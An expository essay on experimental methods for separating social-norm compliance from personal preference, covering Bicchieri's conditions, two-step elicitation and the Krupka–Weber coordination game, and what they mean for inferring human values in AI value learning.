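# Telling Norm-Following from Personal Preference: Experimental Methods and Their Use in AI Value Learning

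## What has to be told apart: preferences, personal norms and expectations about others

A social norm is an informal standard of behaviour that members of a group believe the group shares, such as tipping a waiter or giving up a seat to an elderly passenger. Social norms make it harder to infer what people want from what they choose. Someone who follows a norm may agree with it, or may follow it only because everyone else does and would disapprove of anyone who didn't. Behavioural economists and philosophers have designed experiments to tell these cases apart, mostly by asking people about their beliefs as well as observing their choices. The same problem arises for value learners, which are AI systems that infer what people value from their behaviour or their answers.

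A small example illustrates most of the difficulty. Anna and Ben each receive $10, which they may share with a stranger, and each gives away $5. Anna thinks an equal split is right, and acting on that belief is worth $6 to her. Ben has no view of his own, but he believes that most people in his position split the money and that most people think he ought to. Meeting those expectations is worth $6 to him. The table shows the total dollar value of each option to Anna and to Ben.

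| | Keep everything | Split equally | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, when others expect a split | 10 | 5 + 6 = 11 | Split |
| Ben, when others expect a split | 10 | 5 + 6 = 11 | Split |
| Anna, when nobody expects a split | 10 | 5 + 6 = 11 | Split |
| Ben, when nobody expects a split | 10 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Keep |

As long as others expect a split, nobody could tell Anna from Ben by watching them, however many observations they made. If the sum rises to $14, a split costs $7 and both keep the money (14 against 13). If it falls to $8, both split. Varying the stakes shows only that each of them values splitting at $6. Anna's utility is *m* + 6*s*, where *m* is the money kept and *s* is 1 for a split and 0 otherwise. Ben's is *m* + 6*sE*, where *E* is 1 while he holds those expectations about others and 0 when he doesn't. If *E* equals 1 in every observation, the two formulas are identical.

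### The dictator game

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money from the experimenter and decides how to divide it with a second player, who has no say. In the standard version, the players are anonymous and play only once, so the dictator can't expect a later favour in return for giving. In the related ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case both get nothing.

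A dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it, and many do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2005), in *A taste for fairness*, reports that in experiments from the 1990s the most common gift was nothing and the average was about 20% of the sum. In double-blind versions, where even the experimenter could not link a choice to a person, 64% gave nothing. The game removes both the threat of rejection and the prospect of meeting again, so it is useful for studying the motives that remain, which include both Anna's and Ben's.

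Bicchieri also asked 126 students at Carnegie Mellon University about a hypothetical dictator with ten dollar bills. About 68% said an equal split was fair. Only about 13% expected it to be the most common choice, and almost 56% expected most people to keep everything. So a person's view of what is right can differ greatly from their forecast of what others do, and neither can be used as a measure of the other. Bicchieri did not ask what the students thought *others* considered fair, which is the belief that matters most for Ben.

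### How an unmodelled convention turns into a preference

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that automate the observer's task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and the algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from records of behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A common version assumes that people pick better options more often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* is the total reward that follows from the action and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best one. The designer usually decides in advance what the reward may depend on. Suppose it may depend on the money kept and on whether the split was equal. Given Anna's and Ben's choices over a range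 of stakes, the algorithm will assign both of them a taste for equal splits worth about $6, and will wrongly predict that Ben would keep splitting equally in a place where nobody else does. The fitting procedure does not reveal this error, because the model fits Ben's choices as well as Anna's.

Economists face the same problem when they study human behavior. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, describe a woman who divides her time between paid work and home. Her utility rises with the goods her wage buys and the time she spends with her child. It falls if she works more hours than a gender norm allows, because her peers disapprove. She could work short hours because her wage is low, because she has a strong preference for time at home, or because of the norm. An analyst who leaves the norm out of the model will attribute its effect to her wage or her preferences.

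Görges and Nosenzo give the real example of Germany. Shortly before reunification, more than 90% of East German women were in the labour force, against no more than 60% in the West, and decades later East German mothers still worked at rates closer to men's. Commentators often attribute this to more egalitarian norms in the East, but the East also kept a denser daycare network, and its employers may discriminate less against mothers. Görges and Nosenzo conclude that researchers have to measure the norm itself, and that showing it causes the behaviour also requires something external to shift the norm.

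### Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm

Bicchieri's theory specifies exactly what an observer would need to know about Ben by distinguishing kinds of belief. An empirical expectation is a belief about what most people in one's group do in a given situation. A normative expectation is a belief about what most of them think one ought to do in that situation. A personal norm is a person's own view of what is right or appropriate, whatever others think; Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, call it a personal normative belief. Normative expectations are therefore beliefs about other people's personal norms, and they can be wrong. The group here is the reference group, the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to the person choosing. For a father deciding about his daughter's marriage, it might include the village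 elders and some relatives in another valley, but not the rest of the country.

*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), sets out when a rule *R* is a social norm in a population for a certain type of situation. The situation has to be one where people's interests conflict but where they could also gain jointly, and a sufficiently large part of the population has to meet two conditions:

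1. Each of them knows that *R* exists and applies to situations of this type.
2. Each of them prefers to conform to *R* in such situations, on condition that
   - she believes that enough people conform to it (the empirical expectation), and
   - she believes that enough people expect her to conform (the normative expectation), or believes that they expect it, would prefer it and may punish or reward her.

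The second condition describes a conditional preference, which means that a person prefers an action only if she has certain expectations about others. Here, others "expect" her to comply in the sense that they think she has an obligation to, and don't merely predict that she will.

Under this definition, a norm can exist even where nobody visibly obeys it. It exists if enough people have the conditional preference, but they follow it only if they also believe that its conditions hold. Bicchieri's example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and claim a favour in return. They were avoiding a norm of reciprocity, and a record of their behaviour would contain hardly any reciprocity. People also differ in how many others must conform before they will, so the same information about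 what others do will change the behaviour of only some of them.

In this account, a norm need not be backed by sanctions. Some people comply out of fear, some to please others, and some because they accept the expectation as legitimate and would comply even if no one were watching. Anonymity removes the first two reasons but not the third, so it does not by itself make norm-followers act only on their private wishes.

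Bicchieri presents this account as a "rational reconstruction". It holds that most compliance is automatic, and that the beliefs and preferences behind it are dispositions that people notice only when something disrupts them. For example, a man who has always told the truth may learn that everyone around him lies, and discover that his own honesty was conditional.

### Customs, moral rules and conventions

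Many common behaviours do not depend on expectations in this way. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but each would wear one even without that expectation. The table sorts shared practices by which expectations, if any, a person's preference for them depends on.

| Practice | Depends on what others do? | Depends on what others think one ought to do? | What would end it |
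|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | No | No | People see that its original purpose is gone |
| Moral rule | No | No | People change their own view of what is right |
| Convention | Yes | No | People expect others to switch |
| Social norm | Yes | Yes | Either expectation fails |

Driving on the right is a convention. A driver keeps right to avoid a crash, and would keep left if everyone else did, whatever anyone thought of it. Expecting others to keep right is enough reason to do the same because conforming is already in the driver's interest. For a social norm, expecting others to conform may not be enough. A person who expects everybody else to share money may still be tempted to keep it all if nobody would mind them doing so.

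The same practice can belong in any row, as Bicchieri and her co-authors illustrate with child marriage. Parents may marry off a young daughter out of custom, because their parents did. They may believe that girls must be chaste and that early marriage protects them, which makes it a moral rule. They may not believe this themselves but think that their neighbours do. Or they may just be unable to afford her keep, in which case no norm is involved. The practice looks the same in each case, but the remedy depends on the reason for it. If the reason is money, better incentives could persuade parents one family at a time, whereas a social norm has to change across the whole reference group because no family wants to be the first.

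These categories are less clearly separated in practice than in the table. A convention can become a social norm when breaking it hurts other people, which is why people blame a reckless driver rather than just thinking him foolish. Bicchieri also concedes that even moral commitments give way under extreme pressure, citing the testimony of concentration camp survivors. "Unconditional" is therefore best read as "insensitive to others' behaviour under normal conditions", which are the only conditions most experiments can create.

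### When everyone is wrong about everyone else

Normative expectations are beliefs about what other people believe, so everyone in a group can be mistaken at once. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm but comply with it, and each mistakes the others' compliance for support. Bicchieri describes how this could sustain veiling in a community where most women dislike it: each woman sees the others veiled, infers that they are devout, and concludes that they expect her to veil too.

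In the early 1970s, interviewers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would let an apartment to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Some may have overstated their own willingness, so the real gap between what landlords would do and what they expected of others may have been smaller. Pluralistic ignorance is the worst case for a value learner, because a reward function fitted to the behaviour would describe a preference that hardly anyone in the group has. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

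### A rival definition: norms as shared judgements

Some definitions of a norm leave out the conditional preference. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber treat a norm as a group's shared judgement of how appropriate each possible action is. Such a norm attaches a degree of approval or disapproval to every action, and does not have to single out one as required. Giving $4 of $10, for example, can be slightly less appropriate than giving $5 but much more appropriate than giving nothing. Görges and Nosenzo favour the same view, arguing that the pressure to give up a bus seat depends both on how badly people think of those who stay seated and on how well they think of those who stand.

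The two definitions can classify the same case differently. If everyone in a town thinks littering is wrong and would refrain even if the neighbours littered, the town has a norm against littering by Krupka and Weber's definition, because the judgement is shared. Bicchieri would call it a moral rule that many people happen to hold, because nobody's preference depends on anyone else. The choice of definition also determines what counts as evidence. Ratings of appropriateness can establish that a norm exists in Krupka and Weber's sense, but finding out whether it affects choices requires a separate estimate of how much weight people give it. To establish a norm in Bicchieri's sense, researchers need evidence of what people would do if they stopped expecting others to comply or to care.

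A third account, by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, requires that many members of the group actually hold the supporting attitudes and that many know this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents it alongside Bicchieri's. Under pluralistic ignorance the first requirement would seem to fail, so a rule that everyone obeys and nobody likes would not be a norm. Bicchieri's definition counts it as one, which is a good reason to prefer her definition when inferring preferences from behaviour.

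### Three things that "preference" can mean

There are two defensible answers to what Ben prefers. In terms of material self-interest, he prefers to keep the money, since $10 is more than $5. In his overall ranking of the options, which includes everything he cares about, he prefers to split it. A personal norm, which Anna has here but Ben does not, is different from both kinds of preference. People often have personal norms in mind when they speak of someone's "real" preference or values.

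Records of choices and inverse reinforcement learning recover people's overall ranking, but only under the expectations they held at the time. Direct questions about a person's own judgement are meant to measure the personal norm, though social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, can shift the answers towards what the group approves of. Asking people to guess what others answered, or paying them to match others' ratings, recovers expectations and shared standards. These are not preferences in any of the three senses, but an analyst needs them to interpret preferences.

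Experiments that change people's expectations test whether their ranking of the options depends on what they expect of others. Vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical situations in which the researcher randomly varies some features, can test this too, but people only report what they would do. Changing who can see a choice isolates the part of the ranking that depends on being seen. Experimenters mostly set material self-interest themselves through the payoffs, then estimate how much weight people give money relative to their other motives. *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior* (Bašić and Verrina, 2020) did this across four economic games and found that personal norms and social norms are distinct and that both help predict what people do, so most people are probably guided by both.

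### Is the wish to conform not a preference too?

An economist may object that the distinction is unnecessary. If "preference" means whatever a choice reveals, then Ben prefers splitting to keeping, and there is nothing left to explain. His wish to meet others' expectations is as much his own as Anna's conviction is hers. According to Lahno's *Norms as Equilibria*, the natural way to handle seemingly "counter-preferential" choices within rational choice theory is to add a social preference to the utility function. The best-known example is Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, in which people lose utility when they get less than others and, to a smaller degree, when they get more.

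The algebra partly supports the objection. Suppose a player gives away *x* out of *M* dollars, where *x* is at most half of *M*. In Fehr and Schmidt's model her utility is *M* − *x* − *β*(*M* − 2*x*), where *β* here stands for her guilt at being ahead. In Bicchieri's model it is *M* − *x* − *k*(*N* − *x*), where *N* is the gift that the norm prescribes and *k* is her sensitivity to the norm. If *N* is *M*/2 and *k* is 2*β*, the two expressions are identical, as Bicchieri points out. A researcher who observed only such gifts, however many, could not tell a taste for equality from obedience to a norm of equality.

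Guilt at being ahead and the pull of a norm still predict different behaviour once expectations change, because the guilt is a fixed trait while the pull of a norm depends on beliefs. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, describe a later version of the model with a switch on the norm term. The switch is 1 if the player believes that every other player will follow some rule, and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, only the money counts. The switch plays the same role as *E* in Ben's formula.

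Bicchieri proposed a test in 2005. A dictator chooses between $6 for herself with $1 for the recipient, and $5 each, and learns that the recipient doesn't know that any game is taking place. A dictator with a taste for fair outcomes should choose as she would in the ordinary game. Bicchieri predicted that a large majority would take the $6 with a clear conscience. The test doesn't fully separate norms from preferences, because her own definition of a norm refers to the expectations of a population, and the recipient's ignorance doesn't change what everyone else expects. To tell a norm-follower from someone who simply cares about the other player's welfare, Bicchieri also proposes a game in which the second player must do the opposite of the first. The first player then has to choose between cooperating with someone who will defect and defecting on someone who will cooperate. A benevolent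 person should accept being exploited if the loss is modest, whereas a follower of a cooperative norm has no reason to.

The reply's weakness is that the theorist can choose *N* freely. In an experiment by Falk and colleagues, responders in an ultimatum game rejected an $8–$2 division 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered $5–$5, but only 9% of the time when the sole alternative was $10–$0. A fixed dislike of inequality does not easily explain the difference, because the division offered was the same. Bicchieri explains it by saying that the alternatives change which norm, if any, the responder thinks applies. That is plausible, but so is the simpler idea that responders punish bad intentions, and a theorist who may pick the norm after seeing the rejections can fit nearly any result. Hausman's *Fairness and Social Norms* (2008), a largely friendly comment on Bicchieri's book,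 argues that norms cannot account for the ultimatum results without a separate theory of fairness. The claim that Ben differs from Anna therefore has content only if someone measures Ben's expectations independently of how he splits the money. Whether a value learner ought to count his $6 for less than hers is a separate, ethical question.

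## Asking for people's own view, then for their guess about others

The simplest way to find out what Ben expects of other people is to ask him. In two-step elicitation, researchers ask people for their own judgement and then pay them to guess what others answered. *Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) introduced the method for an experiment on how expectations affect giving in the dictator game.

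### The procedure

A researcher who suspects a norm of equal splitting would proceed as follows:

1. Describe the situation and the action. Participants read the rules of the dictator game and see the possible divisions.
2. Ask each participant whether a dictator should split the money about equally. Pay nothing for the answer.
3. Ask how many of the other participants answered yes. Pay a bonus for a correct guess.
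4. Ask separately how many dictators actually split the money about equally. If a record of their choices exists, pay for a correct guess here too.

Step 2 measures the personal norm, step 3 the normative expectation and step 4 the empirical expectation.

Researchers can reward truthfulness with a bonus only if they can check the answer. Nobody can check what Anna really thinks a dictator should do, so a bonus at step 2 could only reward her for giving a particular answer, whether or not she meant it. At step 3, the researcher can check her guess against everyone's answers from step 2. Bicchieri explains in the lecture slides *Measuring Social Norms* that people often have only hazy ideas of what others think, and paying them gets them to concentrate on the question. The purpose isn't to get correct guesses, since the researcher hopes to detect sincere mistakes about other people.

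The bonus depends on what others *said*, which may differ from what they think. Unless participants trust each other to be honest, they will report their beliefs about what others say publicly rather than what others really think.

For step 4, the researcher first has to find out what people do. Monitoring them avoids the errors of self-reports, but Bicchieri notes that it can be impossible and can change how they behave. Asking them is easy but relies on them answering honestly.

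### What the answers show about motives

Suppose a researcher visits two offices of 100 employees each and asks about replying to colleagues' messages on Sundays. The figures are invented.

| Out of 100 employees | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Say that one should reply | 80 | 20 |
| Average guess of how many said so | 78 | 75 |
| Actually reply | 85 | 85 |
| Average guess of how many reply | 83 | 84 |

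In Office A, people's own views match their guesses about others. Bicchieri takes such agreement as a sign that a norm probably exists, but warns that it could also reflect a moral or prudential rule that people hold independently of one another. These figures would fit both an office full of people like Anna who know each other well and an office whose members all approve of replying but would stop as soon as their colleagues did.

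Office B is a case of pluralistic ignorance. Only 20 people think one should reply, so at least 65 of the 85 who reply are not acting on a personal norm. But this doesn't show that they reply because they misjudge their colleagues' opinions. They may reply only because they want a lighter Monday or because their manager promotes people who answer quickly.

Each person's pair of answers is more informative than the totals. An employee who replies, thinks that one needn't, and guesses that most colleagues think one should is probably like Ben. One who replies, thinks that one should, and guesses that most colleagues disagree is probably like Anna. An employee whose own view matches their guess about colleagues could be like either. Most people in Office A are in this group, so even a large sample there may contain only a few people who help separate the two motives.

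Bicchieri and Chavez (2013), in *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, describe a player who always offers half in the ultimatum game. She may be less generous than she seems. She might think smaller offers are perfectly fair but expect her opponent to reject anything less than half. If so, she will probably offer less once she can do it with impunity.

### Yes or no, or degrees of appropriateness

The method leaves many details to the researcher. Plaß tested several of them at Paderborn University in *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure* (2025). In an online dictator game, 438 people in the UK decided how to divide £2.50, and a random draw later determined whose decisions counted. Participants in the baseline group made their choice and then rated how appropriate it was to give a "fair share", meaning £1 or £1.25, on a four-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate.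 They also guessed the most common rating, earning 25p if they were right, and said whether they expected others to give a fair share. The other three groups each differed from the baseline in one way: one answered the questions before choosing, one received no bonus for correct guesses, and one also rated a "low share" of 25p or 50p.

Bicchieri and Xiao, in the original questions quoted by Plaß, asked participants to answer yes or no and then to estimate how many people in the room had said yes. This format is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish lukewarm from strong approval. In Plaß's experiment, roughly nine in ten participants rated a fair share as at least somewhat appropriate, and roughly nine in ten expected others to do so. A yes/no question would have shown no gap between participants' own views and their guesses about others. On the four-point scale, 59% personally chose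 "very appropriate", but only 39% expected it to be the most common answer.

When answers are graded, a participant's guess about others may not show how divided the participant thinks they are. Plaß couldn't ask for an exact number because online participants may drop out, and asked for the most common rating instead. Someone who expects 95% to choose "very appropriate" therefore gives the same answer as someone who expects 40% to choose it and the rest to be spread across the other ratings.

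The bonus seems to have helped, although most people guessed wrong even with it. With the bonus, 41% correctly guessed that "very appropriate" was the most common rating, compared with 28% without it. The evidence is modest, since the difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.03) but would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

### "Fair", "should" or "appropriate"

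*Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure norms, reports that some researchers ask what is fair, some what people should do and some what is appropriate. These are different questions, since someone may think it appropriate to give $4 out of $10 without thinking that anyone *should* give $4. The choice of word can also determine which norm the researcher finds. When some members of a group have more to contribute than others, one norm may favour equal treatment and another treatment in proportion to means or contributions. Charness and colleagues warn that the word "fair" might lead participants to think of the proportional norm, even if they know that both could apply.

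Bicchieri recommends asking the question in several ways, for instance whether people should use a toilet because it is right and whether it is wrong not to, and then averaging the answers. Averaging reduces random error, but if the wordings bring different norms to mind, the average doesn't describe any of them. It is safer to compare the answers before combining them.

Plaß borrowed the rating question from Krupka and Weber but dropped "socially" from "socially appropriate". This makes sense for a question about people's own views, because "socially appropriate" invites them to report the group's standard instead.

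### One action or several

Asking about a single action can hide disagreement about the alternatives. In *Behaving as Expected* (2010), Bicchieri and Chavez used an ultimatum game with three options. The proposer could split $10 equally, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin toss decide between the two. Responders marked every option they considered fair, which could be none or all, and then guessed how many others had marked each one.

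The 2013 study also asked proposers these questions, with 32 people in each role. Everyone considered the equal split fair, so asking about that option alone would have shown perfect agreement. But when both sides knew that the coin was available, 81% of proposers and only 52% of responders considered it fair.

The answers also showed that some people acted against their own judgement. In one condition, responders who received $2 couldn't tell whether the proposer had chosen that division or the coin flip had produced it. Fifteen of the 32 proposers chose to keep $8, and 11 of those 15 had said that this was unfair. On average, the 15 believed that only 21% of responders thought it fair. Most of them were therefore following neither a personal norm nor their normative expectations. The 2010 study did not ask proposers for their own view, so it could not distinguish those who sincerely found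 an uneven offer fair from those who thought it unfair.

In Plaß's group that was asked about two actions, about two-thirds of participants expected others to find a fair share appropriate and a low share inappropriate, but 24% expected others to approve of both. Those 24% have little reason to feel pressure to give more, yet a question about the fair share alone would not have distinguished them from the majority.

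Asking additional questions can affect the answers. When people also rated the low share, their ratings of the fair share did not change significantly, but 74% expected others to *give* a fair share, compared with 63% in the baseline. Plaß had predicted no difference and reports a one-sided p-value of 0.04. A two-sided test, which suits that prediction better, would give about 0.08, so the difference may well be due to chance.

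### Before or after the decision

Asking people what they ought to do may remind them to do it. Earlier experiments on whistleblowing, public goods and the ultimatum game had suggested that questions asked before a decision could influence it, and Plaß expected the same. But 78% gave a fair share when the questions came first and 74% when they came afterwards, a small difference that chance could easily explain. With about 110 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Plaß also points out that most people know the norm of equal division so well that they may not need reminding. Asking the questions first could matter more where a norm is less familiar.

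Asking people about their beliefs after a decision lets them adjust their answers to fit what they have just done. Asking beforehand doesn't fully prevent this. Bicchieri and Chavez asked their questions before each decision, but participants already knew their roles, and the proposers' views already suited their interests. A researcher with a larger sample can avoid the problem by randomly assigning one group to answer the questions and another to make the decision, but then can't match anyone's beliefs with their own choice.

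### Answers that make people look good

Participants aren't rewarded for being honest about their own view, so social desirability bias can affect their answers at step 2. Whether it also affects their guesses about others depends on what they know. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees privately think one should reply on Sundays, but 60 say so because they suspect their manager will see the answers. An employee who believes that 20 agree, and doesn't suspect anyone of lying, guesses 20. She loses the bonus, but the researcher has measured her normative expectation correctly. An employee who expects the false answers guesses 60 and wins the bonus, and the researcher wrongly records that she believes 60 employees think one should reply on Sundays.

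Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024), in *Measuring norms*, tried to induce this bias. They varied the threat of punishment by third-party monitors to give participants in one treatment a reason to misreport their views on a variant of the dictator game. In the preregistered analysis, the effect was relatively small and not statistically significant. Exploratory analysis suggested that it matters whether participants realise they have an incentive to misreport. As Charness and colleagues summarise the conclusion, the bias threatens the method if people know they have a reason to misreport their own view and are sophisticated enough to recognise, when guessing, that others had the same reason.

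Plaß goes too far in concluding from this result that the method is not in itself prone to social desirability bias. Participants in a laboratory game about money may overlook an incentive to lie that would be obvious to villagers answering questions about domestic violence. Aycinena and colleagues themselves advise researchers who study sensitive local norms to design their studies to minimise the bias.

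The bias is especially troublesome because it can look like pluralistic ignorance. If employees in Office B like to appear relaxed about work, more than 20 of them may privately think that one should reply, in which case the real gap between views and guesses is smaller than it appears. Plaß's data could reflect the same bias. Only 10% of respondents said that a low share was appropriate, but 28% expected "appropriate" to be the most common answer. They may have underestimated how much others care about fairness, or overstated how much they care themselves.

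One test is to give a random half of the sample more privacy and see whether their answers differ. Bicchieri describes a way of doing this with a die. Each person secretly picks a number from 1 to 6 and rolls. If the die lands on that number, they answer yes whatever they think, and otherwise they tell the truth. Nobody can then infer a person's view from a yes, but the researcher can still estimate the group's. If *t* is the true share of people who would honestly answer yes, the expected share of yes answers is

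*y* = 1/6 + (5/6)*t*, and so *t* = (6*y* − 1)/5.

If 40% answer yes, the estimate is (2.4 − 1)/5, or 28%. If 45% answer yes when the researcher asks directly, some of them are probably exaggerating. But because the die hides each person's view, the researcher can't see how that view combines with the person's guess and behaviour, which is the best evidence for telling Ben from Anna. The die may also fail to make people more honest. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that common remedies sometimes confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

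### Projecting one's own view onto others

False consensus is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's view. It shows up when people with opposing views make different guesses about the same group. Suppose employees guess how many of the same 100 colleagues think one should reply on Sundays. If those who think so themselves guess 80, and those who disagree guess 40, at least one group is off by 20 or more.

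Some projection is reasonable. A new employee who has met nobody else in the office has only their own opinion to go on, so it is sensible to lean towards it. People also tend to know others who think as they do. A correlation between people's own views and their guesses about others is therefore a warning sign, but researchers need further evidence before they call it a mistake.

Bicchieri and Chavez's 2013 study comes close to providing it because they assigned the roles at random, so proposers and responders should have been equally well informed about how people like themselves think. Yet when both groups guessed how many responders considered the coin toss fair, proposers guessed 76% on average and responders 46%. The true figure was 52%. The coin gave proposers a chance of keeping $8, and being a proposer made people both more favourable to it and more confident that responders approved.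 With 32 people in each role, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but knowledge of different social circles can hardly explain it.

False consensus makes it harder to separate personal norms from normative expectations, because it leaves few people whose guess about others differs from their own view. It also tends to hide pluralistic ignorance. In Office B, it would lead the 80 people who reject Sunday replies to guess that most colleagues reject them too, so it is hard to explain an average guess as high as 75 by false consensus.

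### Norms that the question creates

A false positive occurs when the method indicates a shared normative expectation even though people consider every available action acceptable. Charness and colleagues consider this a particular risk when participants must pick one action. Suppose a researcher asks 100 people whether water, juice or tea is the most appropriate drink to order at a working lunch. Nobody minds what anyone orders, but they have to name one, and 70 choose water because it seems the safest answer. Participants can predict this, so on average they guess that 68 people chose water. These figures resemble those from Office A, and a careless researcher would conclude that there is a norm of ordering water.

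Paying people for accurate guesses doesn't prevent the error, because their guesses are already accurate. Asking about each drink separately exposes it, because people can then call all three appropriate. If they do, and expect others to do the same, ordering tea breaks no rule and the agreement on water is not a norm.

In a separate paper also called *Measuring Norms*, Bogliacino, Aycinena and Kimbrough (2023) used short descriptions of everyday situations to test whether three methods could recover existing norms. The two-step method succeeded, but it was more prone to false positives than Krupka and Weber's coordination game. An easy safeguard is to add a choice that nobody could object to, such as the colour of a notebook. If the questionnaire detects a norm there too, its other findings need rechecking.

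## Paying people to match each other's ratings: the Krupka–Weber method

Two-step elicitation first asks people what they themselves think is right, and nobody can check their answers. Krupka and Weber skipped this question in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013) and instead paid people to give each action the same rating as most other people in the session. According to Charness and colleagues, economists have adopted and tested this approach, called coordination-game elicitation, more widely than any other measure of norms.

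### How a session runs

1. Describe a situation in which one person, "Individual A", has to make a choice. The raters only read about it and don't play.
2. List every action open to Individual A, with its consequences.
3. Explain the rating task with an unrelated example. Krupka and Weber used a wallet left in a coffee shop, which Individual A could take, leave alone, hand to the manager or ask other customers about.
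4. Ask participants to rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate.
5. Before they start, tell them that a random draw will pick one action at the end. Anyone whose rating of that action matches the most common rating in the session earns a bonus.
6. Score the four ratings as -1, -1/3, 1/3 and 1, and average them for each action.

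The method produces an appropriateness rating for every action, including those nobody recommends. Krupka and Weber paid a bonus of $5 or $10, depending on the location, on top of $7 for turning up. Some later researchers compare each rating with that of one randomly chosen participant instead of the most common one, which is easier to explain and gives people much the same incentive.

The scale has four points because fewer would blur differences between actions, while more would make it harder for people to match. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because people unsure what to choose might all settle on it. The scores are equally spaced for convenience, and nobody has shown that the step from "very" to "somewhat" inappropriate is as large as the step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate". Krupka and Weber did, however, get similar results when they used the median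 rating instead of the mean.

### Focal points

The rating task is a pure coordination game, in which players gain only by making the same choice as others. If everyone else rates a $2 gift "very appropriate", each player does best to do the same. Unanimous agreement on that rating is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. The same is true of unanimous agreement on any of the other three ratings. With eleven actions to rate, there are 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, patterns of unanimous ratings, and players earn the same amount under each.

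The payoffs give players no reason to prefer one pattern to another. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people solve such games by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone because of their shared culture and experience. In *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020) demonstrated this by showing 50 online workers four faces of equal size, ranging from a frown to a broad smile, and offering each worker $2 for picking the most popular one. Most (78%) picked the broadest smile. Their comments suggested that some associated a happy face with winning money and expected others to do the same.

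Krupka and Weber's method works in a similar way. If people share a view of how appropriate an action is, and a researcher asks them to match each other's ratings, the shared view is the obvious one to choose. The method requires the group to have such a view and raters to use it to coordinate. The same approach can measure other kinds of agreement. In *Harnessing the Power of Focal Points To Measure Social Agreement*, participants had an incentive to coordinate on whether the tone of news stories was positive, negative or neutral.

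### Giving $2 or taking $3

To test the method, Krupka and Weber needed two situations with the same payoffs but different norms. In their standard dictator game, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing, and the dictator may give any whole number of dollars. In their "bully" game, both start with $5, and the dictator may give up to $5 or take up to $5. Both games allow the same eleven final divisions, but the dictator reaches them through different actions. To end with $8 and leave the recipient $2, the dictator gives $2 in the standard game and takes $3 in the bully game.

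Krupka and Weber recruited 199 raters in Pittsburgh and Michigan, of whom 107 rated the standard game and 92 the bully game. The table shows the mean ratings for seven of the eleven divisions.

| Dictator / recipient | Standard game | Mean rating | Bully game | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | Give $0 | -0.80 | Take $5 | -0.90 |
| $9 / $1 | Give $1 | -0.64 | Take $4 | -0.83 |
| $8 / $2 | Give $2 | -0.44 | Take $3 | -0.67 |
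| $7 / $3 | Give $3 | -0.16 | Take $2 | -0.38 |
| $6 / $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | -0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Leave as is | 0.93 |
| $0 / $10 | Give $10 | 0.18 | Give $5 | 0.04 |

Raters of both games judged the equal split most appropriate and taking or keeping everything least appropriate. Between these extremes, they judged the same division more harshly when it came from taking than from giving too little. The difference is significant at the 1% level for each of the four divisions from $9/$1 to $6/$4. For $8/$2, the most common rating was "somewhat inappropriate" in the standard game and "very inappropriate" in the bully game.

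The last row shows how an average can hide disagreement. Giving away all $10 has a mean rating close to zero because raters were divided, with 43% calling it very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate. Krupka and Weber suggest that some raters may have thought it possible to be too generous, as with an embarrassingly expensive gift.

### Two predictions

Krupka and Weber assume that people care about money and about the appropriateness of their actions. The utility of an action is

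*u* = *V*(*m*) + *γR*,

where *m* is the money the dictator ends up with, *V* is its value to her, *R* is the action's mean rating and *γ* is her norm weight, the strength with which appropriateness moves her choice. Their predictions follow from comparing differences in *R* between the two games.

Moving from an equal split to $8/$2 lowers the rating by 1.31 in the standard game (from 0.87 to -0.44) and by 1.60 in the bully game (from 0.93 to -0.67). The drop is larger in the bully game for every division that leaves the dictator with more than $5, although the dictator gains the same extra money in both games. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted more equal splits in the bully game.

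They also predicted that, among dictators who keep more than half, a larger share would take everything in the bully game. Leaving the recipient $2 instead of nothing raises the rating by 0.36 in the standard game but only by 0.23 in the bully game, so there is less reason to stop short of taking it all. If the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*u*), the odds of choosing $10/$0 over $8/$2 are

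exp[*V*(10) − *V*(8) − 0.36*γ*] in the standard game, and

exp[*V*(10) − *V*(8) − 0.23*γ*] in the bully game.

The odds are higher in the bully game by a factor of exp(0.13*γ*), whatever the value of money.

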